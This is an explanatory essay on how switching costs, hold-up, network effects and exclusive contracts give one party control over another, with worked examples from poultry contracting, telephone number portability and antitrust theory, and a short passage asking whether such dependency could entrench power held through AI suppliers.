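# How contracts, debt, data ownership and switching costs give control, and whether they could entrench power in AI

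## How the cost of leaving becomes control

Control through dependency is the power one party has over another because the other would lose more by ending the relationship than by giving in. It doesn't require legal authority or the threat of violence. Economists study it mostly as switching costs and bargaining, and sociologists as dependence. It occurs between lenders and borrowers and between software firms and their customers, and it has become a practical issue for firms and governments that build on AI systems they do not own.

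Chicken farming in the United States is an everyday example. A processing company owns the birds, supplies the feed and sets the production methods. The farmer owns the chicken houses, usually with a loan against them, and receives a fee for raising each flock. Farmers have almost no other way into the business. In 2020 they raised 99.5 percent of American meat chickens under contract, according to Agriculture Department figures reported by the news site Sentient. AgWeb's *A Chicken Deal* describes an Alabama couple, the Staples, whose first contracts ran for seven years, long enough to give them and their lender some security. As they added houses, the contracts grew shorter, until they were working from flock to flock with $250,000 invested in each building and no promise of another delivery of chicks.

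Suppose the company now wants new equipment in the houses. According to *Time to Break up with Big Chicken?* (2022), a report by Farm Action, which is an advocacy group and not a neutral source, the grower must install the upgrade promptly and pay for it, and often has only one processor to work for. The grower could refuse, but the houses are of little use for anything except chickens, and the loan payments continue whether or not birds arrive, so the grower buys the equipment. The US Department of Agriculture's guide *Growers’ Rights in Poultry Growing Arrangements* says that when a company requires an upgrade costing $12,500 or more per structure, the department looks for "coercion, retaliation or threats", among other things.

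The grower is an *autonomous actor*, meaning a person, firm, state or AI agent that chooses its own actions and is not under direct command. The processor is the *holder*, the party that controls what another party depends on. The grower is also the *dependent party*, the one that would be worse off if the relationship ended. The grower's *outside option* is the best result it could get by leaving, such as a contract with another processor or some other use of the land, before counting the switching cost. The *switching cost* is the one-off loss of money, time, data or standing from the move itself. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) traces these costs to any investment specific to the current seller that a buyer would have to duplicate for a new one. Such investments include equipment and hours spent learning a program.

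### The exit condition

Let v be what the relationship is worth to the dependent party and p what the party gives up for it. Let v′ and p′ be the same quantities for the best alternative, and S the switching cost. All of these are present values, meaning that each one rolls a whole stream of future benefits or payments into a single sum today. The party stays as long as

v − p ≥ v′ − p′ − S

The most that the holder can demand on top of the present terms is the gap between the two sides:

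D = (v − p) − (v′ − p′) + S

Suppose a customer gets a surplus of 40 from its current supplier, a rival offers 45, and switching costs 30. The customer would leave if switching were free. With the switching cost, leaving yields 15 and staying yields 40, so the supplier can take up to 25 more before the customer does better by leaving.

The 25 is more than half of what the customer gets, but it is the total for all time. If the supplier wants to collect it as a permanent yearly charge, and the discount rate is 10%, it can charge only 2.5 a year, because 2.5 a year forever is worth 25 today. (If the first payment is due at once instead of at the end of the year, the charge is about 2.27.) The yearly charge is this small because a customer who stays another year only postpones the cost of moving, which saves just the interest on it.

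*Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) reaches the same formula for internet providers. In its model, with a switching cost of s and a monthly interest rate of r, the monthly price can exceed the cost of service by r/(1+r) times s. A switching cost of $100 at 1% a month therefore allows a markup of 99 cents a month. The result also depends on competition between providers. In a similar example on a teaching page from the Tuck School of Business, changing telephone carrier costs $100, and the present value of all future price premiums can reach about $99.

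The bound assumes that the customer foresees later demands. If the supplier takes the full 25 this year, the cost of moving is still 30 next year, and the supplier can ask for 25 again. A customer who expected this would refuse the first demand, but one who believed each demand was the last might pay many times, correctly judging each time that the payment was less than the cost of leaving.

A one-off switching cost that the customer foresees, though, gives the supplier only limited power. For stronger control, the cost of leaving must rise over time or the alternatives must disappear. Suppose the customer's records and habits accumulate with the supplier until the switching cost, S, is 40 instead of 30. The most the supplier can demand, D, then rises to 35. A decline in the rival's offer from 45 to 35 has the same effect. If every rival goes, D rises to 40, the whole value of the relationship,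 but no further as long as the customer can leave and do without. A liability that survives the exit can push D above that limit. If the customer would still owe 20 after leaving and had no replacement for the old supplier, the supplier could demand up to 60. A chicken grower with a loan and only one processor nearby is in roughly this position.

### Hold-up

The grower's trouble began with an investment. Economists use the term *hold-up* when one side worsens the terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press whose owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day in purchase cost spread over time and $1,500 a day to operate.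 Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would recover only $1,000 a day, and the next-best customer on the spot would pay $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500, gaining almost $2,000 a day, and the owner still does better to accept than to refuse. Without the second customer, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day.

These sums are daily, whereas the switching cost in the earlier example let the stronger party extract only the interest on that cost. They are larger because installing the press worsened the owner's alternatives for as long as the press lasts. When it wears out, an owner who has received $3,500 a day for a press that costs $5,500 a day will not buy another. This kind of hold-up therefore ends on its own unless the dependent party must keep reinvesting or has borrowed on the assumption that the original terms would continue.

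Hold-up does not require a monopoly. Many publishers might have competed for the press before the owner installed it, but the publisher gains power over the owner once it is installed. The owner can also gain power over the publisher by threatening to remove the press, if the publisher cannot quickly get another. Klein, Crawford and Alchian point out that this threat is credible even if removing the press would be illegal, because a newspaper cannot wait for a court.

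People who expect hold-up protect themselves, often wastefully, by keeping standby facilities or investing less in anything specialised. Poultry growers seem to do this. Vukina and Leegomonchai found in 2006 that growers under-invest to guard against hold-up, and that the extent depends on the number of processors in the area, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices. This is better evidence than the structure of the contracts alone. MacDonald and Key, in *Market Power in Poultry Production Contracting?*, call it "plausible" that processors exercise market power, given concentrated local markets and short purchase commitments, but those conditions show that processors have the opportunity more than that they use it.

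A party that foresees hold-up can also accept that it will happen and ask for compensation at the start. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, note that this can be efficient, but that it works only if the parties can efficiently move gains from one period to another, which they often cannot.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the general idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom. He saw power as a property of a relationship, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B cares more about the goals that A can help or hinder, and less when B can easily reach the same goals elsewhere. How easily B can do that depends partly on the cost of using the alternatives. For example, a home builder depends on a lender more when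 the builder badly wants the house, and less when other lenders are available.

Emerson left open how the two factors combine, treating it as an empirical question. The exit condition is one way to combine them. It compares what B gets from A, v − p, with what B could get elsewhere, v′ − p′ − S. This yields a number, but many of the things Emerson had in mind, such as respect or friendship, have no price.

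Power in this sense is a potential, so it shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, likewise measure power by the most influence a party could exert, even though it may often choose to exert less. A processor that has never mistreated a grower may therefore have a great deal of power over that grower. But showing that a party could make a demand is not evidence that it has made one.

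Each side usually depends on the other. The processor needs chicken houses, and it would have a serious problem if the growers in a district could all refuse together. Emerson defines a power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power, but he denies that equal dependence eliminates power. Two parties who cannot do without each other may each control much of what the other does.

Emerson also derived four ways in which a lopsided relationship can move towards balance. The weaker party can come to care less about what the stronger one provides, or find other sources for it. The stronger party can come to value more what the weaker one offers, or lose its own alternatives, as happens when growers organise and the processor can no longer replace them one by one. Emerson distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, where the weaker party adjusts its values so that obeying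 is less painful. That can make the relationship calmer, but the imbalance may remain, leaving the weaker party exposed to further demands.

The economist Albert Hirschman called finding another source "exit", and complaining or otherwise trying to change a bad relationship from within "voice". His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* generally treats exit as costless except where loyalty is present, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. But for a dependent party exit is costly, so voice may be all that remains. That also weakens its voice, because the holder knows that it will probably stay.

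Growers can get better results by complaining to someone other than the processor. Garry Staples raised the shrinking contracts at a joint workshop of the Justice and Agriculture Departments. Since February 2024, an Agriculture Department rule has required processors to tell growers what comparable farmers typically earn, which at least helps growers know what to expect. Such protection lasts only as long as the government supports it. The Trump administration plans to repeal rules that protect growers, according to *Massive giveaway to Trump donors buried in obscure government document*, a report in the newsletter Popular Information.

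### What the holder can demand

Someone who controls another party through exit costs alone cannot make that party worse off than leaving would, whereas someone who uses force can. A command, in the ordinary sense, works because the recipient accepts the other's right to give orders and does not weigh the cost of leaving each time. Persuasion changes what the recipient believes or wants, but a dependent party may comply with a demand it still thinks is foolish. These categories overlap somewhat. Courts enforce debts and contracts, so many exit costs depend partly on state force. Emerson's cost reduction describes people who comply reluctantly at first and later come to agree.

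Most of the economics concerns prices, but a holder can collect D in forms other than higher prices. Emerson deliberately put no limit on the kind of action that dependence could be used to obtain. In his example, a person is drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect. In the numerical example, the customer will accept any instruction that costs it less than 25, whether to pay more, drop a second supplier or keep quiet about a defect.

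The bound limits only the cost to the party that obeys, so obedience can be worth much more than that to the holder. Keeping quiet might cost the customer 5 and be worth 500 to the supplier. A modest switching cost that could support only a small price rise might therefore be enough to secure something important. But an instruction about conduct is harder to enforce than a price rise, which is collected automatically. The holder has to notice disobedience and be willing to lose the relationship over it. If the holder needs the dependent party's business, its threat to end the relationship may not be believed.

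### Two meanings of lock-in

*Commercial lock-in* is a state in which switching costs keep a party with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The customer who stays at 40 when a rival offers 45 is locked in. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, uses the term only when switching costs are so large that changing supplier is "virtually unthinkable". He cites an estimate that installing a company-wide business software system cost eleven times the price of the software, once consultants, retraining and new infrastructure were included. Farrell and Klemperer say that lock-in is seldom absolute, as the example shows, since a rival could win the customer by improving its offer by slightly more than 25 or by paying most of the switching cost.

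*Long-run lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who holds power, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Stead and Hobbs mean this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* when they describe disempowerment that becomes structurally entrenched, in an order that people cannot meaningfully contest or reverse.

Commercial lock-in does not by itself show that lock-in will last in the long run. The exit condition describes one party and one supplier, and it holds only until the benefit of a better alternative outweighs the cost of moving. Extending it to the distribution of power in a society requires explaining why the same supplier would keep its position as products change, and why neither a rival nor a government would find it worthwhile to pay for everyone to move at once.

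Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the mechanisms of entrenchment. They suggest that societies could come to depend on AI because its capabilities become essential or because the alternatives disappear, which closely matches Emerson's two factors. But a society can depend on electricity without depending on any particular power company. Similarly, if AI's capabilities became essential, a society would not necessarily depend on any one supplier. It would do so only if the other suppliers were missing or too expensive to switch to.

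## Switching costs and network effects

Besides equipment and learning costs, switching can involve search costs, such as the time it takes to find out what the alternatives are. Contractual costs come from the terms of sale. For example, a traveller who changes airline gives up the benefit of frequent-flyer points, and exclusive contracts can be much harsher. There are also psychological costs, and Farrell and Klemperer cite research showing that people come to like a product more because they have already chosen it.

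The type of switching cost affects whether customers face it again when they next switch. Someone who has learned two programs can return to the old one without relearning it, but someone who rents equipment faces the cost again each time they change rental company. Search costs fall on new customers as well as existing ones. Losing frequent-flyer points by switching airlines is an unusual cost because the old airline keeps roughly what the traveller loses, so the loss doesn't use up society's resources.

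### A bargain, then a high price

The basic model of switching costs has two periods. Klemperer developed it in the 1980s, and Farrell and Klemperer give its simplest version. Suppose two identical firms can each supply a product at a cost of 50 per period. One buyer needs one unit in each period and would have to spend 40 to switch firms between periods. Neither firm can commit to a future price, and there is no discounting.

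In the second period, the rival will charge as little as its cost, 50. Switching would cost the buyer another 40, so the current supplier can charge 90 (strictly, a penny less) and keep the sale, earning 40. Both firms foresee this in the first period, so each is willing to lose up to 40 to win the buyer, and they undercut each other until the price reaches 10. The buyer pays 10 and then 90, or 100 in all, the same as two purchases at 50 would have cost without a switching cost. The supplier has power over the buyer in the second period, but the 40 it earns then only makes up for the 40 it lost in the first.

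The markup is the full 40, rather than just the interest on it, because the second period is the last, so a buyer who stays avoids the switching cost entirely instead of postponing it. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a version with no final period, in which new customers keep arriving and new firms can enter freely. If each customer has a 90% chance of still needing the product next period, and money next period is worth 90% of money today, new firms charge 17.6 and established ones charge 57.6. An old customer who leaves pays 17.6 plus the switching cost of 40, and so gains nothing, but the established firm's markup over its cost is only 7.6.

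Farrell and Shapiro's 1988 model differs in that firms cannot tell old customers from new ones and must charge both the same price. In each period, one customer already has a supplier and one is new to the market. The firm with the old customer sets a high price, while its rival, which has no old customer to exploit, wins the new one. The firms swap roles in the next period. Because the firm with the old customer hardly competes for the new one, its rival doesn't have to offer a very low price. Both firms make profits, and customers' initial discounts no longer fully offset the higher prices they pay later.

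### When the early discount falls short

In the simplest model, short-sighted buyers do as well as anyone else. The firms are identical, so a buyer who looks only at today's price still sees it fall to 10. Short-sighted buyers can pay more when the firms differ. Suppose firm A's cost will drop to 40 in the second period while firm B's stays at 50. A could then charge 90, because B cannot go below 50, but B could charge only 80, because A would be available at 40. B expects to earn 30 in the second period, so it will lower its first-period price to 20, for a total of 100 over both periods. To win a far-sighted buyer, A must match that total, so it charges 10 in the first period. A short-sighted buyer compares only first-period prices, so A can win at 20, then charge 90, and collect 110 in total.

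Weak competition at the start does more damage. If only one firm is selling when the buyer first needs the product, nothing forces it to offer a discount. The buyer then pays 50 in the first period and 90 in the second, for a total of 140. Even with several firms, the discount may not reach the buyer. With a switching cost of 60, a full discount would require a first-period price of minus 10, and a firm that pays people to take its product will attract many who never buy from it again. Firms may spend the money on advertising instead, which leaves them with no extra profit and customers worse off. Discounts can also distort what people buy. In Klemperer's example, printers are cheap and ink is expensive, so people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little.

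The result also fails if buyers and suppliers expect cheaper competitors to enter. Suppose everyone knows that several newcomers will be selling at 20 by the second period. Without a switching cost, the buyer would pay 50 and then 20, or 70 in total. With a switching cost of 40, switching to a newcomer would cost the buyer 60, so the old supplier can keep the buyer while charging 60, even though its own cost is 50. It expects to earn only 10 in the second period, so it offers a discount of 10 in the first. The buyer pays 40 and then 60, which is again 100 in total, but 30 more than without the switching cost.

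The firms can base the discount only on what they expect to earn. If the rival unexpectedly closes before the second period, and the buyer values the product at 150, the supplier can charge up to 150 after a discount of only 40. The supplier can also lose from a surprise. If nobody had foreseen the cheap newcomers, the supplier would have charged 10 and then 60, and lost 30 overall.

When suppliers compete for a new customer, their bids are especially likely to leave out the value of later demands on the customer's conduct. In the earlier example, silence about a defect costs the buyer 5 and is worth 500 to the supplier. If the supplier asks for silence in the second period and charges 85 instead of 90, the buyer is no worse off, but the supplier gains a further 495 that neither competing supplier bid for at the start. If both had foreseen this gain, they would have competed for it too, and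 the buyer would have received a far larger discount, but the people harmed by the defect would still have received nothing. Farrell and Klemperer similarly point out that a supplier can exploit its customers by reducing quality, which a contract that fixes only the price does not easily prevent.

### Network effects

Switching costs tie customers to their own past choices, while a *network effect* ties them to the choices of other people. A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. It is direct when users gain from being able to reach one another, as with telephones. It is indirect when having more users attracts other products that make the original more useful, such as software for a popular type of computer.

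A hypothetical messaging service has 101 users. Each gets a benefit worth 10 a year from the service itself and 0.5 for every other user, for a total of 60. A rival service is worth 30 a year plus the same 0.5 for every other user, so each user would get 80 if everyone moved. But anyone who moved alone would get only 30, so the old service can charge each user up to 30 a year more than the rival, even though moving itself costs nothing. The supplier can charge this full amount every year because the loss from being alone on the rival network recurs every year, whereas a one-off switching cost would let it charge only the annual interest on that cost.

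What users expect each other to do determines the outcome. A user who expects more than 30 of the other 100 to move is better off moving too, and one who expects fewer is better off staying. "Everyone stays" and "everyone moves" are therefore both stable, and whichever one most users expect tends to happen. Economists call it *tipping* when a network wins because users expect it to win.

The 101 users might agree to move together, as small groups of friends often do. Klemperer describes several ways larger groups can fail to coordinate. Their members may split among different networks, or each may expect the others to choose a poor product because its maker succeeded in the past. Standards organisations can negotiate a common choice, but this is slow when their members want different outcomes. A rival could offer contracts that take effect only when enough people have signed, but these seem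 to be uncommon.

People usually adopt a product one after another, which gives early adopters outsized influence. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the Dvorak layout is much better, and Liebowitz and Margolis disputed his account in 1990. Klemperer thinks early choices had too much weight whoever is right about Dvorak. In the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later develop a better keyboard, but it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait.

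Expectations can also help a firm keep its customers. Klemperer writes that if everyone believes Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, everyone may rationally choose Microsoft even if it never offers high quality or a low price.

All of this assumes that people use one network at a time. *Multi-homing*, using several competing suppliers at once, weakens the incumbent's hold. A user of the old messaging service can install the new one and still get the benefit of 60 a year from the old one, so nobody has to wait for 30 others to go first. Conversations can then gradually move to the better service.

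Multi-homing, or using two suppliers at once, helps a buyer less when it is expensive. In the two-period example, the buyer could spend an extra 40 at the start to set up with both firms, then pay 50 in each period. The total is 140, the same as it pays with no discount and 40 more than it pays with a full early discount. The second supplier is worth the extra 40 only to a buyer that thinks the cost of leaving may grow, or that fears its supplier will make a demand it could not foresee.

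On a *two-sided platform*, two groups deal with each other, such as diners and restaurants on a delivery app, and each cares mainly about how many of the other group it will find there. Suppose that most diners use one app while restaurants list on all of them. Each app is then the only way to reach its own diners, so it can charge restaurants a high commission even though several apps compete. The apps compete for diners instead, perhaps with vouchers funded by the commissions. If diners checked two apps before ordering, a restaurant could drop the more expensive one and lose few customers. A restaurant's freedom to leave an app therefore depends on whether diners use more than one, and its own listings on other apps do little to help.

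### Telling a switching cost from a preference

A person who buys the same orange juice every week may be reluctant to switch or may just like it. The difference matters because a reform that makes it easier to leave a supplier does nothing for a customer who prefers its product. Records of repeat purchases are not enough to tell the two apart, so researchers need other evidence.

Temporary price changes can help distinguish switching costs from lasting preferences. If a shopper who usually buys brand A switches to brand B during a sale and keeps buying B after it ends, the earlier purchase has changed the later choice. A shopper who goes straight back to A probably just prefers it. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) applies this logic to long records of household purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. Its statistical model lets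 tastes vary widely between households, which reduces the risk of mistaking a lasting preference for a switching cost. The estimated switching costs are 15 to 60% of the purchase price.

Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) studied a large firm that had made a major change to its employees' health insurance. His article *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (London School of Economics, 2014) describes a comparison between two groups of employees. One group of about 1,500 joined in the year when premiums rose. The other, similar in size and almost identical in demographics, had joined a year earlier, and many of its members had comprehensive insurance as their default. The newer employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance at its new, higher price. Using a model that also accounts for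 health and attitudes to risk, Handel finds that employees forgo an average of $2,032 a year through inertia.

Changing a health plan surely takes less than $2,032 worth of effort. Many of these employees may never have looked at the new premiums, so the figure is weaker evidence of control than it appears. An insurer can overcharge people who aren't paying attention, but it can't use the cost of leaving to make them do something, because they aren't considering that cost.

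Getting people to choose health insurance more carefully can worsen adverse selection, in which sicker people gather in the generous plan, its premium rises and healthier people leave. Handel found that helping employees to choose better would make this substantially worse. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* reports the same effect on California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate, but finds that the benefit of reducing insurers' market power outweighs it there. The study puts the cost of inertia at 44% of the average premium and estimates that eliminating inertia would cut premiums by 13.2%. The benefit would be much smaller if the insurers had less market power, or if the exchange had no system to manage adverse selection.

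Older estimates of switching costs vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer cite 4.12% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers, and $3.43 for American households changing breakfast cereal, which was more than any of the cereals cost. It seems unlikely that anyone would pay more than the price of a box to avoid trying another cereal, so that figure probably includes some differences in taste. Farrell and Klemperer also note that these studies assume customers think only about the present, whereas the theory is mainly about the future.

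### Do switching costs raise prices?

A firm that must charge everyone the same price can raise it to exploit its existing customers or lower it to attract new ones who will be profitable later. Farrell and Klemperer expect the incentive to exploit usually to be stronger, because customers who will be tied to a product for years have little reason to choose it for a discount that will soon disappear. A low price may even signal higher prices later, since a firm that gains many customers will have more to exploit. Switching costs make customers more responsive to a price cut only if they expect the cut to last longer than their current tastes.

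The best direct test comes from American toll-free telephone numbers. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* studies the introduction of *number portability*, which lets customers keep their numbers when they switch companies. Until 1 May 1993, the three digits after 800 identified the telephone company, so a business that switched lost the number printed on its advertisements and business cards. Regulators also required companies to charge new and existing customers the same price.

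Viard examined 219 contracts for bundles of business telephone services that AT&T issued or revised between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free service. The others, which he used as a control group, contained only services that customers had always been able to move. Portability was associated with a 4.4% fall in the average price across all the contracts. The price of contracts with toll-free service fell by 7.8%, partly after regulators announced portability and partly after it took effect, while prices in the control group did not change significantly. Toll-free service made up only 31% of the average bundle, so he estimates that its own price fell by about 14%. He found about the same fall for toll-free service that AT&T and its main rival, MCI, sold separately.

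Prices might have fallen for other reasons. AT&T lost its exclusive hold on some memorable numbers when portability began, but MCI cut its prices too. Regulators also let customers cancel existing AT&T contracts that day, but this rule covered the control group as well, where prices did not fall significantly. The market was growing quickly, which should have given AT&T a strong reason to keep prices low before portability, when new customers were less likely to leave. Prices still fell after portability began.

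Mobile phones seem to have followed the same pattern. In *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, Chen, Shah and Zhu (2025) find that average prices fell significantly after the United States introduced mobile number portability in 2003, and that larger firms cut their prices more than smaller ones.

Dubé and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for groceries. They put their estimates for orange juice and margarine into a model of competing brands and compared prices with and without switching costs. Prices were lower with switching costs, by as much as 18% in the published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*. Customers in the model sometimes change brand despite the switching cost, so brands cut prices to win their rivals' customers and those customers' future purchases. This limits what the rivals can charge. In one simulation, average prices were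 lower than without switching costs even though customers stayed with their brand 77% of the time. Prices rose when switching costs were high enough, and they rose at every level of switching cost when the researchers assumed that firms ignore the future.

These findings can be reconciled because the markets differed. A business with its number on thousands of catalogues had far more to lose by switching than a shopper choosing juice, and AT&T and MCI sold most toll-free service between them. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argues that the grocery result holds fairly generally when firms are similar and switching costs are low. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* concludes that switching costs should raise concern only in concentrated markets, and Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, finds that they are more likely to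 raise prices in the short run than in the long run. The evidence differs too, since Viard observed prices before and after a real change, while the lower grocery prices come from a simulation that uses real purchases. Viard's result is the better guide to markets with large switching costs and few suppliers.

### Competition for the customer

A sceptic could argue that suppliers' power over existing customers does little harm if firms compete hard enough to win those customers in the first place. The customers are then compensated up front for the higher prices they pay later, as in the example where the buyer pays 100 either way. Farrell and Klemperer agree that this can happen. Network effects can make this early competition unusually fierce, because people want to join the likely winner and care less about which product suits their own tastes.

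Early discounts often fail to give customers back all the profits that firms later make from locking them in, and firms may waste the money on marketing instead. Where network effects are strong, the discounts go to the early adopters whose choices decide which product wins, while later customers pay the high prices. Firms also make products incompatible on purpose. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers could not sell blades for them. He recommends a cautious presumption in favour of compatible products, and particular suspicion of firms that choose incompatibility when they could have avoided it.

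Even a full discount compensates the buyer for the supplier's power without reducing it, since the buyer would still lose 40 by leaving.

Competition for customers also requires that new firms can enter. Switching costs alone leave some room for entry, because a firm with many existing customers tends to keep its price high to profit from them, which lets smaller rivals win new customers. In a two-firm model by Beggs and Klemperer that Farrell and Klemperer describe, market shares return quickly to a stable level after any disturbance, so a lead it creates does not last. Large economies of scale can reverse this and let the leader drive the others out. Entry is also much harder for a firm that must win over its rivals' existing customers to reach a workable size than for one that can survive on new customers alone. With strong network effects, even new customers want to join the network everyone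 else uses, and Klemperer judges that entry against an incompatible network is "often nearly impossible".

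## Contracts that make leaving costly

Some switching costs exist only because of a contract. A customer who cancels early may owe a fee, a shop may have promised to stock only one brand, and an employee may have agreed not to work for a competitor. In the exit condition, a fee adds to the switching cost, S, while a promise not to deal with rivals removes the best alternatives from the comparison. Either way, the other side can demand more later, so it is not obvious why anyone signs such a contract.

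Some contracts that make leaving costly also protect the customer. Farrell and Klemperer note that some sellers offer "life-cycle" contracts, which specify every future price, so the supplier cannot later charge a locked-in customer more than they agreed. Many contracts set only current terms, though, and a customer who accepts an exit fee while later terms remain open has no such protection.

### The Chicago argument

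From the 1950s, scholars of the Chicago School argued that a seller could not profit by paying its customers to avoid rivals. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) traces the argument to Aaron Director and Edward Levi. Richard Posner and Robert Bork later concluded from it that antitrust law should ignore contracts that appear to exclude competitors.

Suppose a monopolist earns 7 from a customer who has no other supplier, and the customer would be 9 better off if a rival entered and drove the price down to cost. The customer would want at least 9 to promise not to buy from the rival, but the monopolist would pay at most 7, so they cannot agree. The customer's loss is larger than the monopolist's gain because the customer buys less at the high price, losing the benefit of purchases that earn the monopolist nothing. On this view, a seller that does obtain exclusivity must be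 offering some real benefit, such as better service.

Farrell (2005), in *Deconstructing Chicago on Exclusive Dealing*, objects that this model predicts nobody will ever sign an exclusive contract. People do sign them, so the model leaves something out, and it doesn't show whether what's missing is a benefit or a harm.

The argument also depends on competition pushing the price down to the incumbent's cost. Farrell considers a market in which firms choose how much to produce, so both still earn a margin after the rival enters. If neither firm has any production costs and demand is a straight line, his model implies that the seller gains 10 from keeping the rival out for every 7 the customer loses. The seller could pay the customer 8 for exclusivity, and both would be better off. The rival would lose the 8 it would have earned by entering, leaving the three of them 5 worse off in total.

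### Exit fees that a rival has to cover

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that a buyer and seller can profit from an exit fee even when competition is strong, because a newcomer must lower its price to offset the fee. In a simple example from the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a buyer values one unit of a product at 1, and the incumbent can make it for 1/2. A rival may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

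Without a contract, the rival wins the sale when its cost is below 1/2, which happens half the time. It charges 1/2, and the buyer keeps the other 1/2. The rest of the time the incumbent has no effective competition and charges 1, so it makes a profit of 1/2 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer and the incumbent therefore each gain 1/4 on average.

Now suppose the incumbent offers a contract with a price of 3/4 and damages of 1/2 if the buyer goes elsewhere. To win the sale, the rival must charge 1/4 or less, because 1/4 plus the damages comes to 3/4. The buyer pays 3/4 in total whoever supplies the product, and keeps 1/4, the same as it could expect without the contract. The incumbent does better, earning 5/16 on average. Three-quarters of the time it makes the sale and earns 1/4, and otherwise it collects 1/2 in damages without producing anything.

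| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival makes the sale | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Buyer's average gain | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Incumbent's average profit | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Rival's average profit | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Total for all three | 5/8 | 19/32 |

The total falls because a rival with a cost between 1/4 and 1/2 stays out, even though it could make the product more cheaply than the incumbent. The incumbent wants some rivals to enter. Georgiadis explains in *Module 8*, a set of lecture notes on exclusive contracts, that its aim is to take part of the newcomer's profit, which it can do only if the newcomer enters. The waste arises because the incumbent doesn't know the rival's costs and bargains too hard.

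Renegotiation weakens this result. Suppose the rival's cost is 0.40 and it offers a price of 0.45. With damages of 0.50, the buyer would pay 0.95 in total to switch, compared with 0.75 to stay, so it would refuse. But the incumbent could cut the damages to 0.275. The buyer would then pay 0.725 to switch, and the incumbent would receive 0.275 instead of the 0.25 it makes by supplying the product itself. A rival that expects this has no reason to offer a very low price, so the contract no longer extracts anything from it.

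In *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, Spier and Whinston (1995) confirm that renegotiation alone overturns the Aghion and Bolton result. They find that the result returns when the seller can also invest in the relationship, if the rival has market power and the buyer can see the seller's costs but cannot prove them in court.

A firm with many small customers is also unlikely to renegotiate with each of them. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, study markets in which no single buyer's decision determines whether a rival enters. They find that the incumbent can profitably use break-up fees for *foreclosure* (denying or degrading a rival's access to an input or to customers it needs), no matter how much more efficient the rival is. In their model, banning the fees benefits consumers,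 and also benefits society as a whole unless the rival is barely more efficient than the incumbent.

### Naked exclusion

The Chicago argument treats each customer's decision separately. Rasmusen and colleagues noticed that a customer who signs an exclusive contract can harm those who don't sign, because a rival may need several customers to cover its costs. They called this *naked exclusion* because nobody offers an efficiency justification for it.

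The monopolist in the earlier example earns 7 from each captive customer, and each customer would gain 9 from competition. Now there are three customers, and a rival needs at least two of them to enter. Paying all three to sign would cost the monopolist 27, more than the 21 it would earn. But signing two is enough to keep the rival out. That costs 18, which fully compensates those two, and the monopolist still earns 21 from all three customers, leaving it 3 ahead. The third customer loses 9 without having agreed to anything.

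In Georgiadis's account, the monopolist may not even have to pay the 18 if it approaches the customers one at a time. The first customer knows that if it refuses, the monopolist will still find it worthwhile to pay the other two. Refusing gains it nothing, so it signs for free. The second signs for the same reason, because the monopolist could afford to pay the third. Those two signatures keep the rival out, and the monopolist has paid nothing. Georgiadis credits Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston with showing that the monopolist becomes certain to be able to do this as the number of similar customers grows.

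If the monopolist makes every customer the same small offer at once, either all sign or all refuse, depending on what they expect each other to do, as with the messaging service. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a market has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them, so the monopolist can block the rival by signing 86.

This answers the Chicago school's question of why a customer would agree to a harmful contract. Farrell says the customer's alternative to signing may differ from the benchmark for judging the contract. The alternative is to refuse while everyone else signs, and the customer would then pay the monopoly price anyway. Customers would be much better off with competition, but none of them could bring it about by refusing alone.

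Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, accept Bork's point that buying exclusivity from customers is normally too expensive. Their exclusion result depends on conditions such as a minimum scale that a new firm must reach. A customer large enough to support a rival alone could demand full compensation, so Georgiadis expects large customers to get better offers than small ones. He adds that network effects can play the same role as economies of scale, since a new network also needs many users at once.

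Other models do not depend on a minimum scale. Simpson and Wickelgren consider a monopolist that sells to competing customers, such as retailers of the same goods. The monopolist offers a discount now to any retailer that signs an exclusive contract covering later periods. A retailer that refuses loses business to those that accept, so they may all sign, even though they would all pay less in the long run if none did. In Calzolari and Denicolo's theory, a dominant firm has an advantage over its rivals but does not know how much each customer is willing to pay. The firm can sometimes impose exclusivity without compensating anyone.

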